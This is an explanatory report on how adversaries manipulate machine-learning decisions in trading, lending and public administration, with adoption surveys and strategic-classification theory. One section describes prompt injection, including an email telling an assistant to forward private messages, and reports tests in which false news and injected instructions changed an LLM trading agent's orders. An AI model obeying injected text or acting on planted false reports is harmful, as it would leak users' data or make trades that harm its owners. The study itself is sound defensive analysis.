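# How Adversaries Manipulate Machine-Learning Decisions in Finance and Politics

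## Decision systems and the ways outsiders can influence them

In machine learning, an algorithm finds patterns in past data and produces a model that can classify or predict new cases. Trading firms, lenders and public agencies use such models when they decide which shares to buy, who gets a loan or whose benefit claim needs further review. Other people have a reason to interfere, because whoever can steer a model's output can gain money or power from the resulting decision. Computer scientists call the study of such interference adversarial machine learning, and it is older than the current boom in AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces attacks on spam filters back to 2004.

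An attacker has to deal with more than the model. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes a chain in which inputs pass through one or more models, and sometimes a human reviewer, to produce a decision and then an action. Here, "decision system" means the whole chain: the model, its data sources, the rule that turns its output into a decision, and whoever or whatever acts on the result. An attacker can fool the model and still fail to change the decision, because a second data source or an alert employee can stop a bad decision.

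### From a headline to a trade

A trading agent is a decision system that reads the market and the news and issues orders by itself. Wang and Saxena (2026) built a small one in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. Each trading day, the agent collects prices, volumes and technical indicators, the account's current holdings, and text from news and social media. It sends all of this to a large language model, along with written instructions to follow price trends and hold one position at a time. The model returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and two prices at which to close the position. Wang and Saxena ran their agent on historical data, so no order reached a market, but US brokers such as Robinhood now let customers connect similar agents to real accounts.

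Older news-trading software separates scoring the news from deciding what to trade. *First to 'read' the news* (Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) describes algorithms that score an article within milliseconds as positive or negative for a company, and as relevant or irrelevant to its value. A trading firm can feed that score into its own rule, such as selling when the score drops below a threshold. *News-based trading strategies* (2018) treats such tools both as components of automatic trading and as aids for human decision-makers.

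On 23 April 2013, hackers exposed software of this older kind to a false headline when they took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 share index had lost an estimated $136 billion in value, by Wang and Saxena's account. Prices recovered as soon as the hoax came to light, according to Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading*.

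### Where an outsider can reach in

Outsiders can influence a decision system at five points: the events it records, the data feed, the training data, the material the trained model processes, and the computer it runs on.

Someone can mislead a model with accurate data by changing the events that the data records, and checking the data for errors will not catch this. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of "momentum ignition", in which a trader makes real trades to lure others into buying or selling and then exploits the price change. Manheim also cites the energy company Enron. Some electricity markets set prices with software that optimises according to known criteria, so an owner of power plants or lines can time maintenance to get a price that suits it.

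The feed carries records of events to the model, and an attacker can add false records to it. **Spoofing** is the standard example in markets. A trader places orders that he intends to cancel, to create a false impression of supply or demand. A trader who wants to sell at a good price might post large buy orders, wait while other firms' software treats them as demand and bids the price up, sell, and then cancel the orders. Spoofing is illegal because the orders were never genuine offers, whereas Manheim's first example may be legal. An attacker can also hide true evidence. Firms that trade in dark pools, private venues that do not display orders to the wider market, keep those orders out of the data their rivals' models learn from.

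In **poisoning**, an adversary corrupts the data a model learns from. Lohn imagines a manufacturer whose software orders parts for each factory based on past demand. An adversary alters the records so that whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, the next month's shipment of tank oil to Syria falls by half. Once the model has learned this pattern, the adversary can cause an oil shortage in Syria by arranging for extra screws to go to Kazakhstan. Poisoning does not always require breaking into a system. Publishers of training sets often supply only a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

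**Evasion** means changing the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer, without interfering with its training. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checks identities by face recognition for US state benefit agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Federal prosecutors later said a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Vassilev and colleagues count both cases as real-world evasion, though neither required any mathematics.

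Language models receive both their instructions and the material they process as text, and cannot reliably distinguish the two. **Prompt injection** exploits this weakness by adding text to the material that the model then treats as an instruction. For example, an email might contain a sentence telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward private messages to the sender.

False information can sway a trading agent more often than hidden instructions can. When Wang and Saxena inserted instructions into the text their agent read, it changed its decision in 14% of trials, compared with 62% when they inserted false market information. (The 14% becomes 16% without the instructions that tried to misuse tools the agent did not have.) They think this is because the agent has a fixed goal and mostly ignores orders to abandon it, while the goal itself requires the agent to act on bad news. They call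 inserting false information "information injection". It fits the definition of evasion, although the model may interpret a false report correctly, in which case the error is in the report and not in the model's reading of it.

The computer itself is the last point of entry. An intruder who controls it can rewrite the model's objective or alter its outputs, and Manheim observes that this may take much less effort than fooling the model. NIST treats such break-ins as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity, but real attacks mix break-ins with fooling the model. In 2013 the hackers broke into a news agency's account rather than the trading firms' computers.

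Most outsiders also can't see inside the model. An attack made without that access is called a **black-box attack**, and the restriction is milder than it sounds. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool a classifier after fewer than 1,000 trial queries. Wang and Saxena's hypothetical attacker makes no queries and can only post in public.

### Spoiling, biasing and control

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's objective. An attack on *availability* stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on *integrity* makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce output that suits the attacker. An attack on *privacy* extracts restricted information, such as the training data or the model's design. For generative AI, which produces text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth objective, *misuse*, which means getting around the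 owner's limits on what the system will produce.

Privacy attacks matter for manipulation mainly as preparation, because someone who has copied a model can practise on the copy. Most attempts to profit from a decision fall under integrity attacks, but that category is too broad for analysing them because it includes both untargeted evasion, where any wrong answer will do, and targeted evasion, where the attacker picks the answer. A security engineer may see both as failures of the same model, but the difference matters to a speculator, who cannot tell whether to buy or sell ahead of a trading program that has merely become erratic. NIST's distinction between availability and integrity does not solve this problem. It classes poisoning that degrades a model across the board as an availability attack and evasion that produces random errors as an integrity attack, although both leave the attacker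 with a system whose results are worthless.

A scale of three steps puts the attacker's grip on the result first.

| Step | What the attacker achieves | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiling | The results become wrong or unusable, in no particular direction | Accuracy falls, or decisions change, compared with the same system left alone |
| Biasing | The results move in a chosen direction, but the exact outcome stays open | Changes go the attacker's way clearly more often than they would by chance |
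| Control | The system produces a particular decision that the attacker has chosen, reliably enough to profit from it | The attacker names the decision beforehand, gets it in most of a full count of attempts, and stands to gain more than the attempts cost |

Each step makes the attack harder to carry out and harder to prove. A controller has to find one particular answer, which is mathematically a smaller target than the set of wrong answers available to a spoiler.

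Wang and Saxena's results depend heavily on what is counted. Their 62% includes any change in the agent's action or order size, so by itself it is evidence of spoiling. In another 990 runs, they designed each false report to push the agent toward a particular action. The agent changed its decision in 543 of these runs and took the intended action in 474 of the 543 (87%), which is strong biasing. As a share of all 990 runs, including those where nothing changed, the figure is about 48%.

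Two of Wang and Saxena's false reports changed the decision for all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. An attacker would need about that much reliability to control the agent's decisions, although the count again includes any change, whether or not the attacker wanted it. In a simulated campaign, each false signal to buy led the agent to place about $16,000 of orders. Wang and Saxena gave their attacker no capital or brokerage account, so they could estimate but not measure what someone might earn by trading ahead of those orders.

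When a system has only two possible answers, the upper steps become the same, because a fraudster who turns "reject" into "accept" has chosen both the direction and the outcome. The remaining question is how often this works. The ID.me figures don't answer it, because the 80,000 attempts are only the ones the company found, and nobody can count those it missed.

### Who manipulates, and for what

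Some manipulators are the subjects of the decision, such as a borrower who wants a better credit score or a family that wants to qualify for a benefit. They can usually change only their own records, and each needs only one favorable decision. Much of what they do is legal, and some of it is what the lender or agency hoped for. For example, a borrower who pays off a debt to raise a score also becomes a safer borrower.

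Rivals and criminals try to profit from decisions about other people or about a market. Examples include the spoofer and the man with the wigs, who collected money under identities that were not his. They care about whether an attack works predictably, because each attempt costs money and risks prosecution, and an attack that works at random may not earn back what they spend.

Political actors want to influence policy or public impressions. The Week's *The AP Twitter hack* recounts that the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported President Assad, claimed responsibility for the Associated Press hack. Claiming it publicly makes sense for a group that wants attention, but makes little sense for one that has secretly bet on a fall in share prices. Political actors can sometimes stop at the lowest step of the scale. For example, someone who wants to discredit a public consultation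 succeeds once officials can no longer tell which comments are real.

### Fooling the model and fooling its readers

A false headline can reach a trading program, a human trader or both, and the price chart afterwards looks much the same in each case. Many people blamed trading programs for the 2013 crash. Joe Saluzzi of Themis Trading told NPR's Jim Zarroli that the speed of the fall almost certainly came from high-speed trading programs, some of which use news bought in machine-readable form. That is a reasonable inference from the timing, but R&D World cautions that nobody knows for sure what caused the crash.

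People played a much more visible part on 7 April 2025, when a rumour spread that President Trump might pause most of his new tariffs for 90 days. The earliest post Euronews (2025) found came from an X account with about 800 followers, roughly two hours after a television interview with Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett. A larger account repeated the claim and credited Reuters. The news channel CNBC showed it in an on-screen banner, and Reuters then published it, crediting CNBC. Stock markets swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 that morning, according to market data cited by NPR (2025). Trading programs may well have joined in, but journalists at two large news organisations had already repeated the claim. The rumour may have been a mistake rather than an attack. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) attributes the headline to one person's apparent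 misreading of what Hassett said.

*First to "Read" the News* (Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2020) separates the effect of news-scoring software from the effect of the news itself by studying articles that the software had scored inaccurately. The wrong scores moved share prices regardless of what the articles contained, but the distortions were small and the market corrected them quickly. These errors were accidental, and someone who chose them deliberately might do more damage. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that the software alone accounts for swings as large as those of 2013 and 2025.

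An attacker may have to fool a chatbot in order to fool the person using it. Vassilev and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers planted instructions in outside sources and got AI systems to summarize those sources falsely or leave some out. In that case the reader, not a program, makes the decision, and may never look at the original.

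## Surveys of how widely these systems are used and how well they are defended

Most large financial firms now use AI, but very few let it make important decisions alone. The longest run of official figures comes from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, have surveyed the industry since 2019. In their fourth survey, published in October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and others responded. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of them were using AI, compared with 75% of respondents in 2024 and 58% in 2022.

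The two regulators caution against comparing the surveys directly, because both the respondents and the scope changed. Whittaker (2026) points out in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that firms also chose whether to take part. A firm that doesn't use AI has little reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it. The growth is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### How many firms use AI, and for what

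Other estimates of AI adoption among UK financial firms range from 21% to 99%. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* reports the high figure, which comes from Finastra, a company that sells software to banks. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* takes the low figure, which covers firms in finance and real estate, from an official survey in early 2025. Across the whole economy, large firms in that survey were more than twice as likely as small ones to have adopted AI, so much of the gap between the estimates probably comes from how many small firms each survey reached. Large firms handle most of the money, so someone hoping to profit from a manipulated decision will care more about them.

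The share of large banks using AI elsewhere in Europe is close to the UK regulators' figure. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), says that more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI "in some form". The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers a more varied group of 203 financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions, surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these 352 firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level, but only 40% had got past the pilot stage.

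The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) defines AI broadly, as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, including systems that can learn, make decisions or solve problems. The most common type of model that year was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and accounted for 32% of reported uses. Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, made up 10%. By 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of the systems that firms reported. A firm counted as an AI user might therefore have a model that scores loan applications, which a borrower has reason to fool, or a chatbot that drafts meeting notes.

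Much of the use is of the second kind. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of systems in the 2026 UK survey, more than any other business area. The uses that attract fraudsters are also common, though many are still pilots. In the Cambridge survey, 57% of firms had reached at least the pilot stage in fraud detection, and 54% had in credit risk modelling.

The number of banks with a live system can be much smaller than headline figures suggest. In 2025 the ECB held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. It said those ten were about 67% of the large banks that had reported such systems in production, which implies a total of only about 15. The ECB also warned against generalising from so few banks to the whole sector.

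### Advising and deciding

The 2024 UK survey covered automated decisions most directly. Firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some degree of automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. Many of those in between were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions itself but was designed to pass critical or ambiguous ones to a person.

These figures are shares of uses and do not measure what share of decisions a machine makes. A fraud filter that blocks thousands of payments a day counts as one use, and so does a tool that a single analyst opens once a week. The firms rated 62% of their uses as low in importance and 16% as high. The high-importance uses were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking.

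In 2026 the regulators asked about AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Only 105 of the 196 firms completed this longer part of the survey. Of those, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT's figures on how much freedom the agents have roughly show what an attacker would face after fooling one.

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms | What the attacker still has to get past |
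|---|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% | The person who decides |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | The limits set by those rules |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | A human approver, for some actions |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | Mostly checks after the event |

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. No more than 9% of respondents had agents executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, some of the largest US firms, do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Financial Times reporting.

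This is evidence against the idea that autonomous AI traders already fill the markets, but it leaves out two groups that matter for manipulation. Firms may not have counted older news-trading programs, which don't need an "agent" in the current sense. A survey of regulated firms also misses private customers who connect an agent to their own brokerage account. Wang and Saxena's trading agent is closer to what such a customer might run than to anything most banks report using.

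Human approval is also a weaker safeguard when the reviewer has too much to check. The Cambridge researchers argue that AI now writes code so quickly and in such volume that manual review is becoming less effective. A reviewer facing thousands of flagged payments or loan files has much the same problem. None of the adoption surveys measures how often human reviewers disagree with the machine's output, which we would need to know to tell whether their approval is a real check or a formality.

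### Dependence on a few suppliers

Financial firms increasingly buy their AI from third parties, which supplied 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 UK survey, up from 33% two years earlier. Among the systems that firms considered highly important, the third-party share rose from 35% to 53%.

A small number of suppliers dominate. The three largest accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that UK firms reported in 2026. In 2024, the top three model suppliers made up 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022, and the top three data suppliers made up 33%, up from 25%. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic (firms could name several).

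An attack can be more rewarding when firms share a supplier, since a trick that works on one firm may work on others. How likely that is depends on what the firms share. A failure at a cloud provider could spoil many firms' results at once, but two firms that rent computers from the same provider can run completely different models. An attacker who wanted to bias several firms in the same direction would do better to target a model or data source they have in common. Even then, each firm adds its own instructions, records and decision rules, so the same false report might lead one firm to sell and another to do nothing. The surveys count supplier relationships, which isn't enough to work out how many firms would react to the same input in the same way.

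### Regulators and Albania's AI minister

Financial regulators have been slower to adopt AI than the firms they oversee. Of the 130 central banks and other financial regulators in the Cambridge survey, 48% were still exploring AI or not engaged with it at all, 33% were running pilots, and 18% were expanding its use. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) covers a smaller survey of 35 supervisory institutions, about 74% of which used AI, up from 24% in the previous year's survey. With so few institutions, a change in who answered could explain part of the increase. The most common use was summarising documents, which a supervisor can start doing without changing how it makes decisions.

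Some of the regulators' other uses of AI would interest a manipulator more. In the Cambridge survey, 31% of regulators had deployed or were piloting AI for market surveillance and detecting misconduct. A spoofer has to evade this software as well as fool other traders. Some regulators also use AI to analyse responses to public consultations, so anyone who wants to influence a rule has a reason to write for the software as well as the officials. These figures cover only financial authorities and cannot be applied to benefits offices or to ministries in general.

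Albania appears to have gone much further. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and gave it responsibility for public procurement, the government's purchasing of goods and services. If Diella chose the winners of public contracts, any company that learned to fool it could make a lot of money.

So far, Diella does not choose them. When Rama presented a new procurement model in November 2026, the government's news agency stated that technology would support every step but that humans would still make the decisions. In his speech, reproduced in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to begin building the new electronic procurement system. He used the future tense for Diella's role in writing technical specifications, calculating spending limits, and examining and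 evaluating bids.

The schedule has been unclear. The Media and Information Agency's undated notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, states the aim of introducing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said AI would start being used that autumn. A month later Rama was still describing a system to be built, and 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported that the system would include a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, alongside Diella.

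The plans show where a dishonest bidder might try to cheat. Rama said Diella would assemble a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect paperwork. A bidder who now forges a certificate would instead need to get a false entry into a register. Someone who helps write the specifications could also favour one company, even if Diella evaluated every bid correctly.

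Insiders may be a bigger danger than bidders. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* reports, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over alleged tender rigging and cooperation with a criminal group. Replacing officials with software does not prevent the people who run the software from manipulating its decisions.

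### How ready firms are for attacks

In the 2026 UK survey, 94% of the financial firms that answered in full had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. A firm that does neither might not notice if someone gradually skewed its model's decisions.

Monitoring may still miss an attacker, depending on what the firm monitors. In 2024, 88% of the UK firms using AI tracked accuracy and related measures, and 72% tracked robustness and stability. These measures are good at revealing that a model has become worse overall, as it would after spoiling. But a fraudster who gets one bad loan approved among 10,000 good ones barely changes the average. Robustness tests can help with this, but only if they include inputs designed to fool the model. A firm that has tested its model only with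 random noise can still truthfully report testing robustness.

Firms also know least about the systems they buy. Only 24% of firms in the 2026 UK survey said they understood their third-party systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, 凤凰网 reports. A bank that accepts these assurances is trusting the group that seems least worried about adversarial AI. In the Cambridge survey, 35% of AI vendors named it among their top risks, compared with 50% of financial firms and 57% of regulators. Vendors may be less worried because they know their own defences better, or because customers bear most of the loss when a model is fooled.

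The concern in these surveys is mostly about hackers using AI, rather than about anyone fooling models. The Cambridge report uses "adversarial AI" for a kind of cyber threat, and illustrates it with Anthropic's disclosures about its Mythos model, which pointed to a near future of AI systems that are very good at exploiting software flaws. A bank could face that threat without running any models of its own. The UK figures are similarly ambiguous, because a firm could rate the risk as high while thinking only of better phishing emails. In that survey, 57% of respondents rated the present risk of someone exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years.

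None of these figures gives the share of firms that have faced an attack on a model or tested a defence against one. A study of misleading financial headlines included a survey of 27 practitioners, which is too few to estimate a rate for an industry. Larger surveys would also miss attacks that firms have not noticed. A bank that looks carefully for manipulated inputs may report more of them than a bank that never looks, and so appear less secure.

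## When manipulation pays: the theory of incentives

In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most closely with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some of this was to be expected after an oil shock and a property crash, but the worst failures were among the measures that central banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical pattern tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He later explained in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he had meant this as a throwaway line, based on only limited observations.

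The American economist Robert Lucas gave a theoretical reason for such failures. Economists estimate from past data how households and firms behave, but those households and firms were responding to the policies of the time. A new policy changes which decisions are best for them, so the estimated patterns change too. Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) used this argument against the belief that a government could keep the economy permanently strong by accepting permanent inflation. Lucas agreed that the models behind this belief were good at short-term forecasting, but denied that this was evidence of what would happen under a different policy.

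A lender is in a similar position when it uses a **proxy**, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it cares about. Its model may predict defaults very well among past borrowers, who had no reason to adapt to it, but much less well once new borrowers learn what raises a score. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, quote Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, who worries that people now work so hard on their credit scores that the scores may not mean what they used to.

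Goodhart thinks his law is slightly broader than Lucas's critique, because the people who set a target also change their behaviour. They want to report success, so they may ignore manipulation they notice. For example, a bank manager whose bonus depends on approving loans with good scores has little reason to check whether the scores were manipulated.

### A game between the rule-maker and its subjects

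Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. A school could select pupils by how many books their parents own, but parents who heard about this could buy cheap books and leave them unread. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from this example and models it as a game. The game is a common starting point in **strategic classification**, the study of prediction rules whose subjects change their behaviour in response.

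The game has two players, the Jury and the Contestant, and runs as follows:

1. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features, such as the number of books at home.
2. The Contestant reads the rule and may change those features. Each change has a **manipulation cost**, which is what it costs someone to change a feature that the system observes.
3. The Jury applies its rule to the changed features. It succeeds if the result is the one that the Contestant's original features deserved.

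Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. The Contestant therefore makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. On the scale of spoiling, biasing and control, anyone who can make such a change has control over their own decision. The Jury moves first, but it can work out how people will respond and choose its rule accordingly.

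Suppose that a book costs $10, that a place at the school is worth $1,000 to every family, and that the school wants families who originally owned more than 150 books. If the school requires 150 books, any family with more than 50 will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 250, it will admit exactly the families it wanted, because a family that started with 160 books will spend $900 to qualify, while a family that started with 140 would have to spend $1,100, which is more than the place is worth.

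This works because the cost of moving from one number of books to another is the difference in price. For costs of this kind, Hardt and colleagues prove that the Jury can do as well with a single raised bar as with any more complicated rule, and that it can quickly find nearly the best bar from past examples. They tested the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what spammers would lose by changing their messages. Their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even with only a little gaming. But they modelled the spammers' responses, and real spammers might find changes that the model leaves out.

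Other kinds of cost are much harder to handle. Hardt and colleagues show that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can handle every case if, as conjectured, P does not equal NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also treats finding the best rule as intractable and examines how hard it is to find less ambitious solutions. These results concern the worst cases, so a lender with a dozen well-understood features may still find a good rule.

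A higher bar also burdens people who deserved to pass. The family with 160 books already qualified but still had to spend $900. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar example, in which people whom the Jury could easily have recognised as qualified must make extra effort because others might cheat.

Lenders often cite the danger of gaming as a reason to keep their scoring methods secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy works for long, since details leak and outsiders can learn a lot by watching who gets accepted. Secrecy can even make a carefully designed rule worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) considers a Jury that hides its rule but still expects people to respond as if they knew it. Small errors in what people believe about the rule can then cause very large errors in the results. In the school example, suppose parents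 wrongly believe the bar is 240 books. Most of the qualified families will buy just enough to reach 240, and the school will reject them all.

### How far a score moves

Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, so a slightly better score brings a slightly better result, such as a lower interest rate. To calculate how much manipulation to expect, suppose a lender gives each borrower a score of βx, where x is a feature the borrower can change and β is the weight the lender puts on it. Each point is worth one unit of money to the borrower. Raising x by an amount Δ costs the borrower cΔ²/2, so small changes cost little and each further increase costs more than the last. The constant c is higher for borrowers who find manipulation more difficult.

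Changing x by Δ gains the borrower βΔ and costs cΔ²/2, so the borrower chooses Δ to maximize βΔ − cΔ²/2. Raising x slightly further always gains β per unit, but the cost per unit, cΔ, grows with Δ. The borrower stops where the two are equal, at Δ = β/c. This raises the score by β²/c and costs the borrower β²/(2c), half of the gain.

If everyone has the same c, every score rises by the same amount, so the ranking of borrowers stays correct and the lender can subtract the increase. If some people can manipulate more easily than others, the ranking can become wrong. For example, a lender might score two borrowers, Ana and Ben, using a weight of β = 2.

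| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True value of x | 5 | 4 |
| Honest score (βx) | 10 | 8 |
| Difficulty of manipulation (c) | 4 | 1 |
| Change in x (β/c) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rise in score (β²/c) | 1 | 4 |
| Final score | 11 | 12 |

Ana is the better borrower, but Ben ends up with the higher score. Subtracting the average rise of 2.5 from both scores still leaves Ben one point ahead. To correct the ranking, the lender would have to know each person's c, which it usually can't see.

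The lender can reduce the problem by giving x less weight. With a weight of 1, Ana's honest score is 5 and Ben's is 4. Manipulation adds 0.25 to hers and 1 to his, so she still leads, 5.25 to 5. Halving the weight halves the gap between their honest scores but cuts the effect of manipulation to a quarter. Manipulation puts Ben ahead of Ana only when the weight exceeds 4/3.

Lower stakes help as well. If each point of score were worth half as much money, the final scores would be 10.5 for Ana and 10 for Ben, even with a weight of 2. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, find the same pattern in a more general model, where people differ in both their natural behaviour and how easily they can game a measure. As the stakes rise, people's actual behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural behaviour. They add that showing the behaviour to more observers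 can make it less informative for those already watching. For example, a credit score could become a worse guide for lenders if landlords and employers also started to use it.

### Penalties on large weights

Statisticians already have a standard reason to keep weights small. A model with large weights may fit accidents in the training data that won't recur, so many methods penalise large weights during training. Ridge regression limits the sum of the squared weights, and Lasso limits the sum of their absolute values. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, show that these limits also reduce manipulation. (The second author is the Goodhart of the law.)

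They consider a statistician who trains a model on honest past data and then applies it to people who know the weights. With quadratic costs and the same c for everyone, each feature adds its squared weight divided by c to a person's score, as in the calculation for Ana and Ben. The total error is the sum of the squared weights divided by c. Ridge regression limits the sum of the squared weights, so halving the limit halves the error from manipulation. Lasso corresponds to a cost that is near zero for changing a feature by up to one unit and prohibitively high beyond that. Everyone then moves every feature by one unit, and the error is the sum of the absolute weights.

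Tighter limits are a rough remedy, because they also make the model ignore useful information. A statistician who knows the costs of manipulation can do better. If the cost depends on the absolute size of a change, everyone's score rises by the same amount, and the statistician can subtract that amount. If the cost depends on the percentage change, which Hennessy and Goodhart think is more realistic for financial statements, the statistician has to lower the weights. Suppose earnings would have a weight of 3 if firms reported honestly, and c is 4. The lender publishes a weight of 2 instead. A firm with true earnings of 10 then finds it worthwhile to report 15, and its score is 2 × 15 = 30, the same as 3 × 10.

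For more complicated cases, Hennessy and Goodhart suggest a general method. The statistician takes a candidate set of weights, works out how people would respond to it, changes the training data to match, and checks how well the weights predict outcomes in the changed data. The best weights are the ones that predict most accurately in this test. Other researchers have tried a related method on people in Kenya.

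Even when the correction works perfectly, people waste money. In the earnings example, the lender learns exactly what it would have learned from honest reports, but each firm still pays to inflate its figures. The lender assumes everyone exaggerates, so a firm that reported honestly would score only 20. The statistician doesn't bear these costs, so they choose a weaker penalty on large weights than someone who also cared about the borrowers would.

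Averaging several models can reduce the waste from manipulation. Suppose one model puts a weight of 2 on income and ignores savings, while another puts a weight of 2 on savings and ignores income. Their average puts a weight of 1 on each. The sum of squared weights falls from 4 to 2, so manipulation costs fall by half.

All these exact corrections require knowing the costs, and the simplest also require the costs to be the same for everyone. Gamba and Hennesy study a lender that does not know its borrowers' costs, though each borrower knows their own. In one version, a borrower can only choose whether to inflate a figure by a fixed amount. If the figure is a strong enough predictor, the lender may do best by increasing the figure's weight until every borrower cheats, because the lender can then subtract the same amount from everyone. But when borrowers can choose how much to manipulate, as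 Ana and Ben can, they will cheat by different amounts, and no single subtraction corrects them all.

### When an outside attack pays

Ana and Ben both manipulate at least a little, because the first small change takes almost no money or effort. An outsider who wants to profit from other people's decision systems usually has to put in much more of both before gaining anything. He may need to find a weakness, build tools, open accounts and arrange to move the money, and he also risks punishment, so his best choice is often to do nothing.

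Such an attacker should act if his expected gain exceeds his costs plus the expected penalty (the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught). Suppose an attack has a 0.2 chance of working on any one firm and brings in $30,000 when it does, for an expected gain of $6,000 per firm. If the cost and expected penalty total $70,000, attacking one firm isn't worthwhile. But if twelve firms share the same weakness, the expected gain is $72,000, which leaves an expected profit of $2,000.

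The result depends mainly on the assumption that the expected penalty stays the same no matter how many firms he attacks. In reality, more victims probably mean more complaints, more investigators and a longer sentence. The table compares a fixed penalty with one that grows by $5,000 for every victim after the first.

| Victims | Expected gain | Net result, fixed penalty | Net result, growing penalty |
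|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | −$64,000 | −$64,000 |
| 12 | $72,000 | +$2,000 | −$53,000 |
| 66 | $396,000 | +$326,000 | +$1,000 |

With the growing penalty, the attacker needs 66 victims instead of 12. If each extra victim added $6,000 or more to the expected penalty, no number of victims would be enough.

The example also assumes that the attack needs no changes from one firm to the next, that the first victim doesn't warn the others, and that the attacker cares only about the average result. The last assumption matters if all twelve firms use the same model, because the attack may then work on all of them or none. In that case, the attacker would recover his $70,000 only one time in five. If the attack succeeded or failed independently at each firm, he would recover it about 44% of the time, because three successes are enough. The expected gain is $72,000 either way, but a cautious attacker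 might prefer firms whose models differ somewhat.

A bank not worth attacking on its own can become worth attacking when its competitors buy the same model, and the banks have little reason to consider this when they choose a supplier.

### The case that most firms need not worry

Many researchers try to make models robust, so that an adversary can't reliably fool them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies shouldn't do this. Training a robust model can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary cases.

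Raff and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a firm should be willing to give up for robustness. Suppose that a normal model is right 95% of the time, that 1% of its cases are attacks, and that every mistake costs the same. A robust model is then worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, before counting the cost of training it. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, their equation gives a minimum of about 86%. They accept that the difference in cost may be far greater in lending, because an honest borrower who got a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may have sent the money abroad.

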